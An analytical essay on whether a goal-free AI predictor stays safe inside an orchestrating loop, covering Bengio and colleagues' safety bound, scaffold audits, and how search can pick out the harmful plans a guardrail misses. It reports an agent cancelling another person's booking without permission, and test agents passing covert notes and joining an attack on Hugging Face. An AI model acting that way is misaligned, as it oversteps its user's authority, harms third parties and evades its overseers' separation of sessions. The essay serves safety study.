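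A model that writes the queries can have all three properties even if the predictor lacks them. *AI Safety* recounts a case from Australia in which a user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't. The agent had worked out for itself how to pursue the user's goal. If it had sent all its technical questions to a stateless predictor, the predictor's lack of goals would have made no difference unless something else used the predictor's answers to block the action.

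### Agency in plain sight

Bengio and colleagues aim to move agency out of the Predictor and into audited code or human processes. People can read, change or delete a goal written in a program, but they can't reliably find one that exists only in a network's weights.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) provides terms for this arrangement. It describes today's language-model agents as a predictive core, which produces text, and an external runtime, which turns the text into actions. It calls the boundary between them the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Control is exogenous if it sits outside the model, in code or in institutions, and endogenous if the model has learned it. Setting goals, granting permissions, storing memories, deciding when to stop and recovering from errors can each be on either side of the cut. Brains have no comparable boundary, because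 the circuits that predict are closely tied to the circuits for movement and memory.

A strong cut lets developers log every exchange, restrict the tools, limit how often the system acts and add automatic checks without retraining the model. A person who questions a single-pass predictor makes the cut about as strong as it can be, because she performs all those control functions herself.

But an auditor can understand a scaffold's code without learning the system's goal. The scaffold might consist of one instruction, to do whatever a planning model recommends. An auditor could read that and learn nothing about what the system will try to achieve. Bengio and colleagues therefore require more than readable code. Every choice the scaffold makes must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the option with the lower predicted risk of a named harm.

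### What the safety theorem covers

The 2026 paper proves a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous, in this sense, if using it behind the Guardrail raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that withholds every answer. The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities. It shows that

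probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is modest because training never rewards an answer for its consequences. They illustrate the first point with a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 turns each, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

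The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and in practice they might well have a common cause. A Predictor that had learned one wrong rule, for example that flattery is harmless, could misjudge thousands of replies in the same way. The share of such Predictors might then be closer to one in 100 than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem concerns one Predictor that keeps no memory between queries. An orchestrator may call it many times, because the definition of danger covers the whole course of its use. Bengio and colleagues exclude agentic scaffolds and deployments in which several Predictors interact. They also exclude misuse of honest answers, hostile queries, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

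One of the assumptions is harder to satisfy in long loops. The Guardrail judges each answer separately, and many answers that are acceptable alone could add up to serious harm. Suppose each answer can raise the log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the odds) by just under 0.1, and the increases from 100 answers add up. The odds then rise by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to check or assume that the total stays within the limit. They suggest, as one remedy, setting a risk budget for the whole run and dividing it among the answers, but they leave the details to future work.

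The Guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. That is reasonable for a system that only answers questions, but a loop that stops halfway through installing a software patch could leave a hospital's records offline. Bengio and colleagues note that a system that acts needs a safe default action instead.

*AI Safety* concludes that, in general, the boundary of a safety assessment is relative. Once somebody combines a model with a scaffold and guardrails, the combination must be assessed as a new system. A proof about the Predictor is one part of that assessment.

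### Strong search over harmless answers

A predictor with no goals may still produce plans that create agents. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI that only finds the best plan for achieving a goal with its owner's resources. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may be the most effective one. If a hospital manager asks for the best way to shorten waiting times, the answer may well be to put the AI in charge of appointments.

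In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argues more broadly that the danger lies in the search for extremely good answers. Veedrac imagines a careful developer whose system is only a text predictor, with deliberate limits on what it can do. Even if the predictor doesn't want anything, a good enough answer to "how can I achieve this?" may be a program that acts as an agent, perhaps by calling the same predictor repeatedly, because agents are effective at getting things done.

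In a comment on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, one reader called the claim that agency is independent of optimisation power clearly false under any reasonable definition of the two. Agency and optimisation power may usually go together, but that wouldn't make the design much safer, because a person who runs a program without understanding it can start an agent whether or not whatever wrote the program was an agent.

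Short answers offer some protection, since a probability can't contain a program and a 24-token tactic can't contain much of one. But an orchestrator can still optimise strongly using short answers. Suppose a simple program generates a million candidate plans, queries the predictor for each plan's probability of success and of harm, and picks the most promising plan that the Guardrail accepts. If 100,000 of the plans are harmful and the Guardrail wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of them, 100 harmful plans remain. If harmful shortcuts tend to work better than honest methods, the program will probably choose one of those 100.

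In this example, the predictor made scattered, accidental errors, and the search selected the ones that mattered. This weakens the reassurance that harm requires many coordinated errors, because an optimising scaffold can coordinate them. Bengio and colleagues similarly warned in 2025 that sampling plans with a high probability of success might mimic maximising a reward.

Testing the predictor alone may also mislead evaluators about what the loop can do. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, seemingly minor changes to the runtime, such as how it formats prompts or stores memories, can change a system's behaviour considerably. A model can look weak because its runtime is poor, and a small fix to the runtime may reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

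Memory outside the network can have large effects too. OpenAI intended the agents in its 2026 cybersecurity tests to work independently, in separate sessions. *AI Safety* reports that they began leaving notes for one another in a shared service for installing software packages. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, the agents wrote new messages in folder names. Some 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

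Those agents differed greatly from a single-pass predictor because they reasoned at length and could use many tools. But even though each session started afresh, the sessions were no longer isolated from one another once their outputs reached a place that later sessions could read. An outside loop has such a place by design, and the loop's safety depends on who decides what goes into that place and what comes out.

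### An algorithm that nobody in the loop understands

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's plan to build capable systems from many small human contributions. He argued that a tree of well-meaning people could carry out an algorithm that none of them understands, much as a clerk can follow rules for rearranging Chinese characters without knowing Chinese. Their good intentions would then not guarantee that the algorithm was safe.

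A loop can have goals even if none of its steps has any. Schuurmans showed that a simple loop around a language model can run any program, with each call applying one rule of a small machine. If the program plays chess, the whole system prefers winning to losing, although none of the calls mentions chess.

Christiano replied, in outline, that if everyone in the tree is trying to help the person who asked, they should refuse to run a procedure whose effects they cannot judge, as a careful person refuses to run unknown software. They don't have to understand every result, but they need good reasons to trust the methods they use.

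This is fairly convincing for a single human orchestrator who devises her own method, because she sees every query and is unlikely to write out the rules of an unknown agent by accident. It is less convincing if the predictor supplies the method. If she asks it how to approach a problem, receives a 50-step procedure and poses each step as a subquery, she is doing the clerk's job. Checking each step may not help, since the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied looked sound at almost every step. A fixed program is even more vulnerable because it can't refuse to follow the procedure.

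Christiano's reply suggests that the orchestrator should be able to explain why her method ought to work before she uses it. This rule may exclude the methods that would have solved the problem, so she gives up some of the ability that the predictor could have added.

### The path through the person

A person who questions the predictor also carries information from each answer to the next query. Suppose an engineer wants to know why a pump keeps failing. The predictor gives worn bearings a probability of 70% and an unstable power supply 20%, so she asks about the bearings next. Even if she uses a fresh context and never mentions the first answer, that answer determined her second question.

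In a chain of thought, the model would write that worn bearings are the most likely cause and then continue from its own sentence. The two processes have the same structure but differ at each stage.

| Stage | Chain of thought | Loop run by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on a result | Every earlier word stays in the input, in the model's own phrasing | The person decides what to include and how to phrase it |
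| Choosing the next step | The model chooses | The person chooses, under the influence of the last answer |
| Catching a mistake | The model may notice it | The person may notice it |
| Learning from the final result | Training can favour early lines that set up later ones | Training can't favour such answers unless the developer trains on whole runs |

The loop also carries much less information than a chain of thought. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 17 bits, so a chain of 20,000 tokens can pass at most about 330,000 bits from the model to itself. In a loop of 400 subqueries, with each answer a probability rounded to the nearest percent, the limit is under 2,700 bits. That leaves far less room for a hidden plan, but it is still enough to steer an investigation, since 20 yes-or-no answers can select one path out of about a million.

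How much the person filters depends on her knowledge and attention. If the engineer knows pumps well, she may ask about the power supply anyway. If she passes on every answer unchanged and always follows the most likely lead, she does little more than slowly feed the predictor's output back into it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes this as control leaking through recommendations. People who rely on a usually accurate system may stop making real decisions even though they keep formal authority, a tendency called automation bias. The programmers who approved more and more code without comment may have been doing this.

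She could write some of her questions before seeing any answers, so that the answers couldn't influence those questions. But a person's main advantage over a fixed program is that she can change course in response to the answers.

### Answers that make themselves true

Bengio and colleagues accept that a system that only answers questions may count as an agent that acts indirectly, through its users. That would be dangerous if the system had goals, because some answers affect what they predict. Several different answers could then each turn out to be correct, and the system could choose the self-fulfilling prediction whose effects it preferred.

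Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everybody works. An answer *p* is self-consistent if

probability of success, given that the system announced *p* = *p*.

In the example, 10%, 80% and 90% all satisfy this equation, although 80% is an unstable solution. The system influences the company's future by announcing any of these numbers, and nothing in the question determines which one it picks.

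Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, asking how likely the event would be if nobody saw the answer. Heitzig objects that the founder does see the answer, so this probability describes the wrong situation. He wants to remove the system's choice of which answer to give but keep its influence, since people consult a predictor in order to be influenced by it. His system reports a set of probabilities, using a mathematical rule that its designers fix in advance. In simple cases, the set runs from the probability of success if the system stays silent to the self-consistent value that repeated asking would lead to. If those were 30% and 10%, the system would tell the founder "between 10% and 30%". In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, the scaffold instead chooses among self-consistent answers by audited criteria, so some choice remains, but outside the Predictor.

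Predictions can also be self-fulfilling within a loop. If a mathematician asks whether her current approach will lead to a proof and the predictor gives it a 5% chance, she will probably abandon the approach, and the prediction will come true. If she asks whether a particular lemma holds, the answer can mislead her, but it doesn't affect whether the lemma is true. An orchestrator can reduce this feedback by asking about facts that don't depend on what she does next. This is easier in mathematics than in business or politics, where the most useful questions are often about the effects of the orchestrator's own decisions.

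### The incentive to replace the person

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to computation and advice will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. This is because, he says, all problems are fundamentally reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system must choose actions and learn from the results. An agent can also improve how it learns by discovering which information to seek and which calculations to run.

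The economic part of the argument is hard to dispute, since a competitor can avoid the delays of a human orchestrator by letting a model write the queries. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that AI laboratories build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models get much of their ability from predicting human text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that this text already contains the results of people's actions, including solutions and corrections that an agent would otherwise have to discover with great effort. A predictor can therefore learn a lot from other people's trial and error without doing any of its own. But in formal mathematics, researchers can compare the same system before and after it learns from its own attempts, and this learning greatly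 improved AlphaProof. That supports Branwen, at least where a machine can check the results.

Automation can also happen gradually. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will shift from the runtime into the model unless somebody deliberately resists it. When developers train a model on the outcomes of long tasks, it learns which tools to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors. The runtime may look the same even though it controls much less.

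A predictor in an outside loop could change in the same way. If its developer saved the records of successful runs and trained it to give the answers that led to success, it would be learning to steer the loop, even if a person still asked every question. Bengio and colleagues prohibit this kind of training. They allow observations made after deployment to be used as ordinary data in a later training run, but never as a reward.

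One participant in the forum discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* replies that this danger is everywhere, so it is hardly an argument against research on predictors. Someone with a well-aligned agent could probably use the same methods to build a badly aligned one. That is a fair point about research priorities, but this design is unusually easy to convert. Turning a safe agent into a dangerous one would probably take further training, whereas turning the outside loop into an agent may take only a few lines of code that send the person's part of the work to another model. Bengio and colleagues concede that technical measures alone can't prevent such conversions, and also call for laws, incentives and international treaties.

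### Evidence that would help

The arguments about whether the orchestrating loop becomes the agent are mostly conceptual. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports no experiments of its own, and the safety theorem concerns a Predictor that nobody has finished building. Experiments with existing models could still narrow the disagreement.

To find out where a system's goals come from, researchers could give the orchestrator different goals while keeping the predictor fixed, then try different predictors with the same orchestrator. If the system's behaviour always followed the orchestrator's goal, the agency would be in the orchestrator, where Bengio and colleagues want it. If one predictor kept steering different orchestrators towards the same outcome, the predictor would have a preference of its own, or at least a bias with the same effect.

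Researchers could also test whether a predictor is indifferent to the consequences of its answers. They could ask the same factual question many times and change only the description of what will follow from each answer. For example, they could ask about the date of a past earthquake and state in some prompts that a probability above 50% will lead the developer to expand the project. The expansion has no bearing on when the earthquake happened, so an indifferent predictor should give the same probabilities every time. Passing would be weak evidence of indifference, because a capable system with goals might recognise the test, but failing would be informative.

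Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but the search could miss dangerous Predictors, so an empty result would not prove it.

Experiments with volunteers could test the path through the person. The volunteers would question a predictor about problems with known solutions while researchers secretly replaced some of its answers with plausible mistakes. The researchers would count how many mistakes the volunteers caught and how often the uncaught ones changed the volunteers' next question. They could also plant the same mistakes in the model's chain of thought and count how often the model recovered. If people caught far more mistakes than the model recovered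 from, the loop would be a real filter for errors. Comparing the first hour of a session with the sixth would show whether volunteers kept catching mistakes over time.
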